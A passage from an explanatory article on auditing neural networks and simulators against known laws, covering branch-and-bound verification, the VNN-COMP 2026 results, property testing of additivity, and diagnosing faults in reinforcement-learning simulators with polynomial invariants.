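This procedure is called branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that several earlier verification methods were special cases of it. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few, but an image has thousands. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues report in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) that splitting neurons instead let them handle image-type networks with many inputs, on which previous methods often failed.

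Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. Interval arithmetic forgets that r₁ appears in both terms of the resistor network. The leading tools instead enclose each neuron's output between straight lines, which preserves some of the connection. For any z between −19 and 19, σ(z) is at most (z + 19)/2. Substituting r₁ − r₂ for z gives

f(r₁, r₂) ≥ ½r₁ − ¼(r₁ − r₂ + 19) = ¼(r₁ + r₂) − 4.75.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −4.25, at (1, 1). This bound still doesn't prove the property, but it is much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than −9 was. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that bounds alone can't always determine whether a property holds, which is why the tools combine them with splitting.

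Bounds can also show that a property fails everywhere in a range. If one resistor is between 9 and 11 ohms and the other is between 1,000 and 2,000 ohms, the correct total is always more than 8 ohms. The network's second neuron is always off in this range, so the network's output lies between 4.5 and 5.5. One calculation therefore proves that the network is wrong for every pair in the range.

### Two copies of one network

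To check a relational property such as symmetry or monotonicity, an auditor can place two copies of the network side by side, give them the inputs x and x′, and treat them as one larger network with the output

d = f(x) − f(x′).

To check monotonicity, the auditor requires x′ to be at least as large as x and asks whether d can be positive. To check symmetry, the auditor sets x′ to x with its two values swapped and asks whether |d| can exceed the tolerance.

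Interval arithmetic places each copy of the resistor network between −9 and 10, so it can only bound d between −19 and 19, although d is always zero. As before, splitting a neuron solves the problem. If r₁ ≤ r₂, the first copy gives ½r₁, and the second gives ½r₂ − ½(r₂ − r₁), which is also ½r₁. If r₁ > r₂, both copies give ½r₂. The network is therefore exactly symmetric.

With larger networks, the second copy adds a lot of computation because it doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check whether every pair of inputs within a distance δ of each other, anywhere in the input range, has outputs within ε of each other. They could prove this only for small networks.

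The first version of VNN-LIB, the file format for these queries, made relational properties awkward to check because it allowed only one network per query. Users had to merge the copies into a new network file by hand. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the tool then checked a different file from the one in use and couldn't apply bounds from one copy to the other. In the new version, a query can declare several networks and state that two of them are the same file.

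A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. This would let someone who has repaired a network try to prove that its outputs have changed by no more than a set amount.

The new format also requires the user to state what kind of numbers the network uses, such as 32-bit numbers. Many tools ignore rounding and assume the network calculates with exact real numbers. A user can still allow this by writing "real", but the query then records that the result may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

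### The 2026 competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results from July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

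α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT was third with 2,679. The share solved depends on the mix of problems, as it did for Błądek and Krawiec's constraints. Almost a third of the problems concern small networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Without them, its share is 91%.

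All three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. The table shows the best result on each of the benchmarks closest to known laws, and on a new benchmark for monotonicity in ACAS Xu.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grids (ml4acopf) | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
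| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts (Collins-RUL) | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Monotonicity in ACAS Xu | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The power-grid networks predict how to run a grid for a given demand. One property is a conservation law: the net power at each junction must equal the total flow in the lines connected to it. The others limit the power in the lines, the output of the generators and the voltage. These laws involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB didn't support, so each network in the benchmark has extra layers that calculate how far its prediction violates each law. The tool then only has to prove that each violation stays below a threshold.

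The test's creators adjusted the threshold and the range of demands until a simple search could no longer easily find a violation. The proofs therefore show that violations stay below a level chosen to make a good test, which may differ from the level a grid operator could accept. Each proof also covers only demands close to one known example.

NN4Sys includes networks that estimate how many records a database search will return, and others that choose the quality of streamed video. Some of these must give a larger output for a larger input, a property called monotonicity. Other problems in the benchmark require the prediction error to stay within a limit, so not all of the 194 proofs concern monotonicity.

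The Collins-RUL networks predict the remaining life of an aircraft part, such as a bearing, from sensor readings. The properties to be proved include monotonicity when readings shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded example. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, so this benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools.

In the last benchmark, four tools found a counterexample to every property. These counterexamples may not be safety problems, since the 35 violations from 2017 were acceptable. The competition's organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether anyone needs the advice to be monotonic in this way.

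### Small regions and unfinished checks

Most of the properties that tools can prove for large networks cover only a small region around one input. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million constants, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property is that small changes to some of the pixels in one photograph cannot change its classification, so another photograph would need a new proof.

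The cersyve benchmark is closer to an audit of a known law, because its properties must hold for every state of a controlled system within set limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 constants and two to six inputs. Proving symmetry over a whole domain is likely to be more manageable for networks of about this size than for the image classifier.

Checks around a single input can also be too slow. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make proofs easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, with the share ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks. These unfinished checks alone used about 35 days of computing time.

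Kaulen built a competition benchmark from 60 of the checks, deliberately including many of the slowest. The best tool solved 38 of them. An audit report should count the unfinished checks separately.

### When a counterexample is valid

Different programs can round the same calculation differently, so a counterexample found by one program may fail when another runs the network. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints. But applying this tolerance to the inputs changes the property being checked, because it allows inputs outside the stated limits.

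For example, one tool could correctly prove that the resistor network never gives more than 10 ohms when neither resistance exceeds 20 ohms. With a small tolerance on the inputs, another tool could submit the pair (20.0001, 20.0001), for which the output is 10.00005 ohms. The competition could have accepted both the proof and the "counterexample" as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software and check the output. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by 0.0001 or less, the tool still receives full points, but its answer can't count against another tool's proof.

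Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The fixed software also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one computer but not on another. An auditor can reduce the problem by writing the tolerance into the property and checking the inputs exactly. To allow an extra 0.01 ohms, the auditor would ask whether the output can exceed 10.01 ohms for resistances of at most 20. Proving a stricter limit than the property requires is also safer. If the tool proves that the output never exceeds 9.9 ohms, a rounding error of 0.0001 can't take it above 10.

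### Counterexamples that a search can miss

Most tools look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random input in the allowed region. It uses the weights to calculate which small change would bring the output closest to breaking the property, makes that change, and repeats. It then restarts from other random inputs.

This search is often effective. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs such a search and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. But a search can miss a counterexample that exists, and Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks to demonstrate this in *SoundnessBench*.

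For each of a set of inputs, they chose a nearby point and trained the network to misclassify that point, while also training it to resist gradient searches everywhere else nearby. They then searched for each planted counterexample with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second program that combines several kinds of search. They kept only the counterexamples that both searches missed, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

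The planted points were hard to find because the network only narrowly misclassified them. In one network, the allowed region extended 0.5 in each direction from the original input, but changing each value of a planted point by no more than 0.00026 was enough, on average, to restore the correct classification.

These networks show that even five million search steps around one input can't replace a proof. Their counterexamples were hidden on purpose, though, so they don't show how often a search misses one in a network trained the ordinary way. The 2026 competition included a new set of 60 problems of this type. SuperSimple found no counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

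### Checking the proof

An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to test four verification tools. For one network with nine of these counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and another tool, NeuralSAT, reported all nine properties as proved. Both tools calculated bounds with the same software library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly. The library's developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues reported it. When two tools agree, an auditor should find out whether they share code.

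A 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, also reported proofs of properties that had planted counterexamples. That year, it reported proofs for every problem in a competition benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool found a counterexample, but the organisers later discovered that the proofs were unsound.

The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, but the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof because the benchmark's creators had removed most problems with counterexamples that a search could find. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

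Rounding is another source of doubt. Reluplex did its own calculations with rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and restarted parts of the calculation when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. An audit report should name the tool and its version, and state whether the proof accounts for rounding.

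One competitor, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples using only a network's outputs, as an auditor without access to the weights would have to. It spreads test inputs evenly over the allowed region, then searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but only 203 of 662 on the sentence classifiers, which have 30. The 20-second time limit on the classifiers may have contributed to the lower rate.

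SobolBox also reports that a property holds if the highest and lowest outputs it has found satisfy that property. Its creator calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, two of its answers were wrong.

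## Additive functions: what queries alone can establish

Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much an auditor can conclude from queries like SobolBox's. A property tester must accept any function that has the property and reject any function that is ε-far from it, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. A function is ε-far from a property if giving it the property would require changing more than a fraction ε of its outputs. The tester may accept or reject functions that lack the property but are not ε-far from it.

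The classic example is additivity:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y.

In a circuit of batteries and ordinary resistors, the current through any resistor is an additive function of the battery voltages. If one set of voltages gives 2 amps and another gives 3, their sum gives 5.

### The three-query test

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a simple test for additivity in 1993. The tester picks x and y at random, queries f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects the function if the first two outputs don't add up to the third. It repeats this with new random pairs, and it doesn't need to know the correct outputs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that two queries would not be enough because some functions are far from additive, yet at any two points they match some additive function.

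The theorem behind the test applies to finite groups, which are finite sets whose members can be added and subtracted without leaving the set. The whole numbers from 0 to 999 form a group if they wrap around, so that 999 + 1 = 0. Let Dist(f) be the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest additive function, and Err(f) the share of pairs on which the test fails. As Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, restate the result, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that

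Err(f) ≥ (2/9) · Dist(f).

Suppose f(x) = 3x on the numbers from 0 to 999, except that f(7) is 20 instead of 21. Dist(f) is 0.1%, so the theorem guarantees that at least 0.022% of pairs fail. The actual figure is about 0.3%, because almost every pair where x, y or x + y is 7 fails.

Aumann, Håstad and colleagues (2002), in *Linear Consistency Testing*, give a stronger bound for groups in which the order of addition doesn't matter. If Err(f) is below 2/9, then Dist(f) is at most Err(f). So if f differs from every additive function on more than 1% of inputs, f fails each test with probability above 1% and passes 300 tests in a row less than 5% of the time. Those tests take 900 queries, regardless of the domain's size.

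An auditor who sees 300 passes can therefore report that f probably agrees with some additive function on at least 99% of inputs. But f may still have exceptions, since the function with the mistake at 7 passes 300 tests about 41% of the time. To prove that a function on these 1,000 numbers has no exceptions, an auditor would have to query all of them, because any unchecked output could be wrong.

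A pass also doesn't show which additive function f is close to. If the true law is 3x, a model that computes 4x passes every additivity test. An auditor needs a known value, such as f(1) = 3, to reject it.

### The proof by majority vote

The proof builds an additive function g from f's outputs. If f were additive, f(x + y) − f(y) would equal f(x) for every y, so the proof defines g(x) as the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y. In the example, 998 of the 1,000 choices of y give 21, the correct value at x = 7. Only y = 0 and y = 7 give something else, because they use the wrong output, f(7).

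Suppose that fewer than 2/9 of the tests fail. For groups in which order doesn't matter, the argument runs as follows:

1. **The votes mostly agree.** The votes of two random members y and z are equal if f(x + y) + f(z) and f(x + z) + f(y) both equal f(x + y + z). Each of these is an ordinary random test, so the votes differ less than 4/9 of the time. This is possible only if the winning value has more than 2/3 of the votes.
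2. **g is additive everywhere.** For any x and y, choose z at random. The equations g(x) = f(x + z) − f(z), g(y) = f(z) − f(z − y) and g(x + y) = f(x + z) − f(z − y) each fail less than 1/3 of the time, so all three hold for at least one z. Adding the first two right-hand sides gives the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).
3. **g is close to f.** Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), more than 2/3 of the tests that use x fail. If such inputs were common, the failure rate would be high.

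An auditor can also use the votes to correct individual outputs. To find the value at 7, the auditor can pick a random y and calculate f(7 + y) − f(y). A swap symmetry doesn't allow this kind of correction. Even for additivity, the votes recover only the nearest additive function, so for the model that computes 4x, they would still give 28 at x = 7.

### Which inputs to compare

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that property testers work well when a function that is far from having a property must violate it in many places. The theorem guarantees this for additivity. For other properties, how often an auditor finds violations can depend on which inputs the auditor compares. Here are two lists of 1,000 outputs that should never decrease from one output to the next, and in both, about half the outputs would have to change to meet that requirement.

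| Outputs | Neighbouring pairs that violate | Random pairs that violate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, …, 500, 1, 2, …, 500 | 1 in 999 | About 1 in 4 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, …, 1000, 999 | About 1 in 2 | 1 in 999 |

An auditor would probably miss the large drop in the first list by checking only neighbours, and the many small drops in the second by checking only random pairs. Comparing inputs at several distances is safer.

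### Outputs with errors

The distance in the theorem measures how many outputs are wrong, but not by how much. The MIT notes give the example of a function that rounds each number from 0 to 8 to the nearest multiple of 3, with arithmetic again wrapping around. Its outputs are never more than 1 away from those of the additive function f(x) = x, yet it is 2/3-far from additive. The exact test would also reject nearly every neural network, as an exact symmetry check would.

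Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld extended the test to outputs with errors. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha, in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, describe two changes to the proof. The new proof uses the median of the votes instead of the most common vote, because votes with errors may all differ, as 20.98, 21.01 and 21.03 do. The resulting function g is only approximately additive, so the proof must also show that an exactly additive function is close to g.

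Hyers had proved a result of this second kind in 1941. Suppose that h(x + y) is always within β of h(x) + h(y). Setting y = x shows that h(2x)/2 is within β/2 of h(x). In the same way, h(4x)/4 is within β/4 of h(2x)/2, and so on. The values settle on a limit T(x), which is additive and differs from h(x) by at most

β/2 + β/4 + β/8 + … = β.

This argument requires doubling x indefinitely, which is impossible on a limited range. Kiwi and colleagues prove a version for integers from −n to n, with a bound of 2β.

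Random tests give a weaker conclusion. Suppose an auditor draws x and y from the whole numbers between −4n and 4n, and the model violates additivity by more than a fixed tolerance β on a share η of the pairs, where η is at most 1/384. Then, by Kiwi and colleagues' theorem, some linear function is within 34β of the model on all but a share 64η of the whole numbers from −n to n.

With n = 1,000,000 and a tolerance of 0.01, an auditor might want to show that the model is within 0.34 of a straight line on 99% of inputs. The test's failure rate must then be below about 1 in 6,400. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 19,200 passes in a row, or 57,600 queries at three queries each. The sums x + y also run up to 8 million, so the auditor has to query the model across a range eight times as wide as the one the conclusion covers. A network trained only on the inner range may fail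 the test for that reason alone.

Kiwi and colleagues also let the tolerance grow with the inputs, but it must grow more slowly than the inputs. The function x log₂(x + 1), extended to negative numbers by symmetry, shows why. It violates additivity by at most |x| + |y|, yet its ratio to x rises from 1 at x = 1 to 10 at x = 1,023, so no straight line stays close to it.

### Functions of many real inputs

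Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, test functions of n real numbers. They measure distance on the inputs that matter to the user, which requires the ability to sample those inputs but no description of their distribution.

After some tests like Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's on inputs from a normal distribution, the tester draws an input p from the user's distribution and compares f(p) with

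k · (f(p/k − x) + f(x)),

where x is random and k is a whole number large enough to make p/k very short. For an additive function, the two are equal. Shortening p matters because p/k − x then has almost the same distribution as the inputs in the earlier tests, whereas p − x might not.

The number of queries is proportional to (1/ε) log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on n. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) simplifies the method and reduces the number to a constant multiple of 1/ε. Both methods test whether a function is additive, which is equivalent to being linear for continuous functions, including the usual neural networks. A discontinuous function can be additive without satisfying f(cx) = cf(x) for every number c.

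The requirement for exact outputs is a bigger obstacle. If p has length 3, Fleming and Yoshida's choice of k is 150. Errors of 0.001 in each of the two outputs inside the brackets could then shift the result by 0.3.

Fleming and Yoshida also prove that an auditor who can't choose the inputs needs a number of examples at least proportional to n. A linear function of 100 inputs has 100 adjustable slopes, so some linear function will fit almost any 100 random examples, whatever the outputs are. A log of a model's past answers can therefore be much less useful than a few chosen queries.

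### Answers that change during the test

These theorems assume that the function does not change during testing. In *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations*, Kelman, Meir and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary who can erase or alter up to t outputs after each query. The three-query test is vulnerable because an adversary who has seen x and y can predict that the next query is x + y.

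Their tester first queries a reserve of random inputs, and only then chooses which of them to combine for the final query. It randomly adds some of the chosen inputs and subtracts the others. The subtractions are necessary because sums alone can miss a constant shift. For example, in arithmetic modulo 3, f(x) = x + 1 passes every test that adds four inputs. The four extra 1s sum to 4, which equals 1 modulo 3, and f also adds 1 to the sum of the inputs. But f is not additive, because f(0) is 1 and an additive function must give 0 there.

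The tester needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε + log t, so even a powerful adversary adds few queries. But the adversary must alter an output before the tester queries it, so an online service that reads each query before answering could do more than this model allows.

### How many random tests are enough

For most properties, no theorem links a few violations to many others, and an auditor has to rely on the share of tests that fail. If 0.1% of inputs violate a property, the probability that 3,000 random tests miss them all is

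0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

| Share of inputs that violate | Chance that 3,000 tests find none | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 1 in a trillion | 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.7% | 3 million |

If 3,000 sampled inputs all pass the test, the auditor can reject, at the usual 95% confidence level, the claim that 0.1% or more of inputs violate the property. This holds regardless of how many input variables the model has. Testing a swap symmetry takes two queries per sampled input. The bound applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled, so users who send very different inputs may see many more violations.

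Sampling both inputs at random cannot effectively test a zero condition such as f(0, x₂) = 0. On the unit square, the points with x₁ = 0 form an edge with no area, so random samples essentially never land on it. A model could return 0.2 everywhere on that edge and still pass any number of random tests. The auditor has to set x₁ to zero and sample only x₂. The rule that two equal resistors in parallel have half the resistance of one also needs a targeted test, because random resistances are almost never equal. The auditor has to set the two resistances equal and sample their shared value.

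### What a grid can guarantee

With one extra assumption, queries can limit the violation everywhere. Suppose that a model's inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and that its output changes no faster than its inputs: if no input changes by more than d, the output changes by at most d. To check a swap symmetry, define the violation size as

v(x) = |f(x) − f(x̃)|,

where x̃ is x with two of its values swapped. Moving x by at most d changes each of the two outputs by at most d, so v changes by at most 2d.

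We can divide the domain into cells with sides of 0.01 and test the centre of each. Every point is within 0.005 of a centre, so its violation is at most 0.01 larger than the violation measured at that centre. If every centre passes exactly, no violation anywhere exceeds 0.01.

With two inputs, this takes 100² = 10,000 cells. With six, it takes 100⁶, or a trillion, and querying them all would take about 32 years at a thousand queries a second. If the output can change ten times as fast as the inputs, the cells must be a tenth as wide to give the same guarantee, which raises the counts to a million for two inputs and a quintillion (10¹⁸) for six.

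As before, the auditor can't get this limit on steepness from queries, because a narrow spike may lie between the queried points. The auditor has to get it from the weights or the model's design.

### Searching for the largest violation

An auditor can often find violations faster by using each answer to choose the next query. A simple directed search for a large v(x) works like this:

1. Test some random inputs and keep those with the largest violations.
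2. Change one input value slightly, up or down, and test again.
3. Keep the change if the violation grows, and otherwise try another.
4. When no change helps, try smaller steps or start again elsewhere.

For example, a model with six inputs between 0 and 1 might be symmetric in the first two, as it should be, except for a bump of height 0.15 around one point and an equally deep dip around the point with those two inputs swapped. Both shrink linearly to zero at a distance of 0.15, where distance is the largest difference in any single input. The symmetry violation is largest at the centre of the bump, where it is 0.3, and falls to 0.3 − 2d at a distance d from the centre.

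Suppose the auditor wants to find a violation of at least 0.25. Only points within 0.025 of either centre qualify, or about three in every 100 million points. Random testing would need about 96 million tests for a 95% chance of finding one. But about 0.15% of points show some violation, so roughly 2,100 random tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding a starting point. From there, steps of 0.025 reach the target within about 360 more tests.

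The search succeeds because it can follow small violations to the large one. If the bump were ten times narrower but just as high, the starting region would be a million times smaller, and the search would usually find no violation to follow. Searches with access to the weights failed to find the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench, and an auditor who sees only the outputs has less information.

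To estimate how common violations are, the auditor needs a separate random sample, because a directed search moves towards violations. No directed search can prove that violations are absent, because for any finite list of queries on a continuous domain, some other function gives the same answers but breaks the property at a point not on the list.

### Sampling weights instead of outputs

In *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, Czumaj and Sohler (2025) apply property testing to the network itself, letting the tester read individual weights instead of querying outputs. They study simple networks whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1. Deciding exactly whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tester answers an approximate version of the question by reading a number of weights that doesn't depend on the network's size.

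Czumaj and Sohler use a different approximation from the one in the additivity test. They count a network as close to a function if changing a small share of its weights can make it compute that function on almost all inputs. Their tester may therefore accept a network that outputs 1 on most inputs if changing a few weights would make it output 0 almost everywhere. They also prove that every network of this kind with one hidden layer is close either to the function that always gives 0 or to the one that gives 1 whenever any input is 1. To learn how the present network behaves, an auditor would still have to query its outputs or analyse all its weights.

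## A simulated pendulum: finding faults from recorded motion

A log of a model's past answers is more useful when the auditor knows a formula that the entries must satisfy. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) used such formulas to find faults in simulators from recorded motion alone. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, often inside a simulator, so an error in the simulator, such as a mistyped mass, can distort what the program learns. *PHYFU* (2023) had already used physical laws to look for bugs in physics simulators.

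### Two kinds of invariant

The main example is Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. According to Gymnasium's *Acrobot* documentation, one end hangs from a fixed point, and a motor at the joint between the links has to swing the free end above a given height. At each step, the simulator outputs six numbers: the cosines and sines of the two joint angles (c₁, s₁, c₂ and s₂) and the angular velocities (ω₁ and ω₂).

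An invariant is an expression whose value doesn't change. For Acrobot, c₁² + s₁² = 1 in every state, whatever the motor does, so an auditor can check it on a single state. Energy stays constant only during a motion with the motor off and no friction, and its value differs from one motion to another. To check it, the auditor has to compare states from the same recording. With Acrobot's standard masses and lengths, the energy is

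E = 1.75ω₁² + 0.5c₂ω₁² + 1.25ω₁ω₂ + 0.5c₂ω₁ω₂ + 0.625ω₂² − 14.7c₁ − 4.9c₁c₂ + 4.9s₁s₂.

It is −19.6 when the links hang at rest and 19.6 when they balance upright.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tested Reacher, a two-link robot arm that moves in a plane. Its outputs include the joint angles and the fingertip's position relative to a target. The angles and link lengths determine the fingertip's position, which gives two more properties to check.

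### Screening: which property fails

Screening compares recordings from a suspect simulator with recordings from a correct one:

1. For each property, calculate the residual, the amount by which the recorded states miss it. For energy, this is the standard deviation along each motion.
2. Divide the residual by the typical size of the terms in the formula, so that properties with large and small numbers are comparable.
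3. Test whether the suspect's residuals tend to be larger than those of the correct simulator.
4. Tighten the test to allow for the number of properties, since checking more of them gives more chances of a false alarm.

Suppose each simulator has eight recordings, and every energy residual from the suspect simulator is larger than every one from the other. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 recordings into two groups of eight, so the probability of this result by chance is about 0.00008. We multiply by three because Acrobot has three properties, which gives about 0.0002, far below the limit of 0.01 that Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael set.

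They also tried cutting each recording into four pieces and treating the pieces as independent. This gave too many false alarms, because pieces of one motion share the same energy. With noisy Acrobot recordings, the test reported a fault in 2.6% of comparisons between two correct simulators, instead of the intended 1%. With whole recordings the rate was 1.4%, which is consistent with 1% given the number of trials.

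### Why a fixed tolerance fails under noise

If measurement adds random errors of about 0.001 to c₁ and s₁, then c₁² + s₁² typically misses 1 by about 0.002, even if the simulator is perfect. A tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore reject a correct simulator, while a tolerance of 0.01 would allow for the noise but miss a fault that multiplies every cosine by 1.002, because that shifts the sum by at most 0.004. Comparing the suspect simulator with a correct one recorded under the same noise avoids this problem, because the noise raises both sets of residuals and the fault raises only the suspect's.

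Without noise, the comparison would count even a consistent difference in the seventeenth digit as a fault, because it uses only the order of the residuals. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore ignore residuals below 10⁻⁸, which is roughly the rounding error in the simulators' outputs. They still need a tolerance, but they base it on the precision of the measurements rather than the size of fault they expect.

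Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, apply a similar rule to neural networks that simulate fluids: the tolerance must exceed the error of the check itself. In an incompressible fluid, the flow into each small region must equal the flow out. On the coarse mesh Li and colleagues used, even the reference flow seemed to break this law, so they did not judge whether the network obeyed it. They rejected this property as a test for air flowing around a wing, because the air's density varied by a factor of about 2.25.

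### Fifteen planted faults

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael wrote their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher and planted 15 faults, one at a time. The table shows some of them.

| Fault | Properties it breaks |
|---|---|
| Acrobot's second link has mass 1.3 instead of 1.0 | Energy |
| Gravity is 9.81 instead of 9.8 | Energy |
| The equations of motion lack a term | Energy |
| c₁ is 2% too large | c₁² + s₁² = 1, energy |
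| s₁ and c₂ are in each other's place | Both sums of squares, energy |
| Reacher's second link is 0.13 long instead of 0.11 | Both fingertip coordinates |

Without noise, screening detected all 15 faults and identified exactly the right properties each time. It raised no false alarms on the two correct simulators.

For screening to tell two faults apart, some check must respond to one but not the other (*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, 2020). Nine of the 15 faults trigger only the energy check, so screening can't distinguish a wrong mass from wrong gravity or a missing term.

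The checks miss any fault that breaks none of the properties. Li and colleagues planted ten faults in the software around a neural fluid simulator, and their checks detected five. The flow check detected faults at the boundaries and one gross scaling error, while the mirror symmetry check detected swapped velocity components and scrambled mesh connections. No check detected a fault that multiplied every output by a constant, even by four. The checks also missed a fault that set the sideways velocity to zero everywhere, because a flow with no sideways velocity still passes the mirror test. Another check detected this fault when it affected only 99% of the mesh points.

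### Attribution: which number is wrong

To narrow down an energy fault, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael work out what the faulty simulator conserves instead:

1. Search the polynomials of degree three or less for the one that changes least during the recorded motions. First exclude expressions such as ω₁(c₁² + s₁² − 1), which are always zero and say nothing about the masses.
2. Allow for an unknown scale and constant, because if E is conserved, so is 2E + 5.
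3. Vary one physical parameter at a time, keeping the others at their specified values, and see which one reproduces the polynomial.

For example, the coefficients of c₁ and c₁c₂ in the correct energy are −14.7 and −4.9, a ratio of 3. If the second link's mass is 1.3, they become −17.64 and −6.37, a ratio of about 2.77. A wrong value for gravity multiplies both coefficients by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 3, so if the ratio is 2.77, gravity can't be the only fault.

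Without noise, this method identified the faulty parameter in all seven faults that consisted of one wrong number, and recovered its value to about one part in ten million. It also correctly found that no single parameter could explain seven of the other faults. The last fault, a small vertical offset in Reacher, involves no physical parameter.

Attribution is much more sensitive to noise than screening. With errors of 0.001, screening still detected 12 of the 15 faults, but attribution identified only two of the seven wrong numbers, both in Reacher. On Acrobot, attribution failed even with errors of 0.00001. It is therefore suited to recordings taken directly from software, not to sensor data.

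This method would probably be hard to use on a neural network too. A network has no weight that stands for the mass of a link, so at best the method could show that the network behaves as if the mass were 1.3. Even that would require the network to conserve some energy very precisely. Screening needs only the recorded outputs and the properties.

### What the list of properties contributes

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared screening with standard statistical tests that check for any difference between two sets of data. When applied to the raw outputs, the tests missed several faults. They also couldn't show which law was broken, because a wrong mass soon changes all six of Acrobot's outputs.

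One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, did almost as well as screening when applied to the residuals for each property. It identified the right properties for 14 of the 15 faults, missing only the vertical offset in Reacher, where the residual was constant in both simulators and the test discarded it. Locating a fault therefore depends mostly on the list of known properties, and an auditor with a good list can use an ordinary statistical test.

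The formulas on the list don't have to be exact either. Screening still located at least 14 of the 15 faults when every coefficient was wrong by about 0.01%, though only three to five when the errors were 10%. Exact formulas matter when checking whether two simulators obey precisely the same equations.

An auditor who only wants to know whether two simulators differ may not need known properties. A test that started both simulators in the same state and compared their outputs step by step detected all 15 faults, even with noise.

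### An audit of 350 pairs of releases

The planted faults were artificial, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared published releases of eleven simulated environments, giving each release the same starting states and actions. They compared 350 pairs, but these came from only 17 software configurations because they compared each configuration with many others.

The paired outputs showed no change in the simulated physics. In 275 pairs, they were identical to the last bit. Most of the others differed only by rounding, but 13 pairs for a double pendulum on a cart drifted far apart. These differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the first step, but the motion is chaotic, so the differences grew until they looked like a change in the physics. In one pair, the difference grew about tenfold every 32 steps. An auditor who compares chaotic systems should look at the first step, before small differences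 have grown.

This result came from comparing outputs directly, without using known properties. Five of the environments had no suitable polynomial property. But checking known properties revealed two problems shared by the releases, which comparing the releases with each other could not show.

In Reacher, the fingertip was about 6 × 10⁻⁹ away from where the joint angles placed it, more than a hundred million times the error in the sums of squares. This happened because the program read the angles after an update but read the fingertip position before it had been updated too. One extra function call fixed this. The screening test would not have flagged the discrepancy, which is below the 10⁻⁸ limit.

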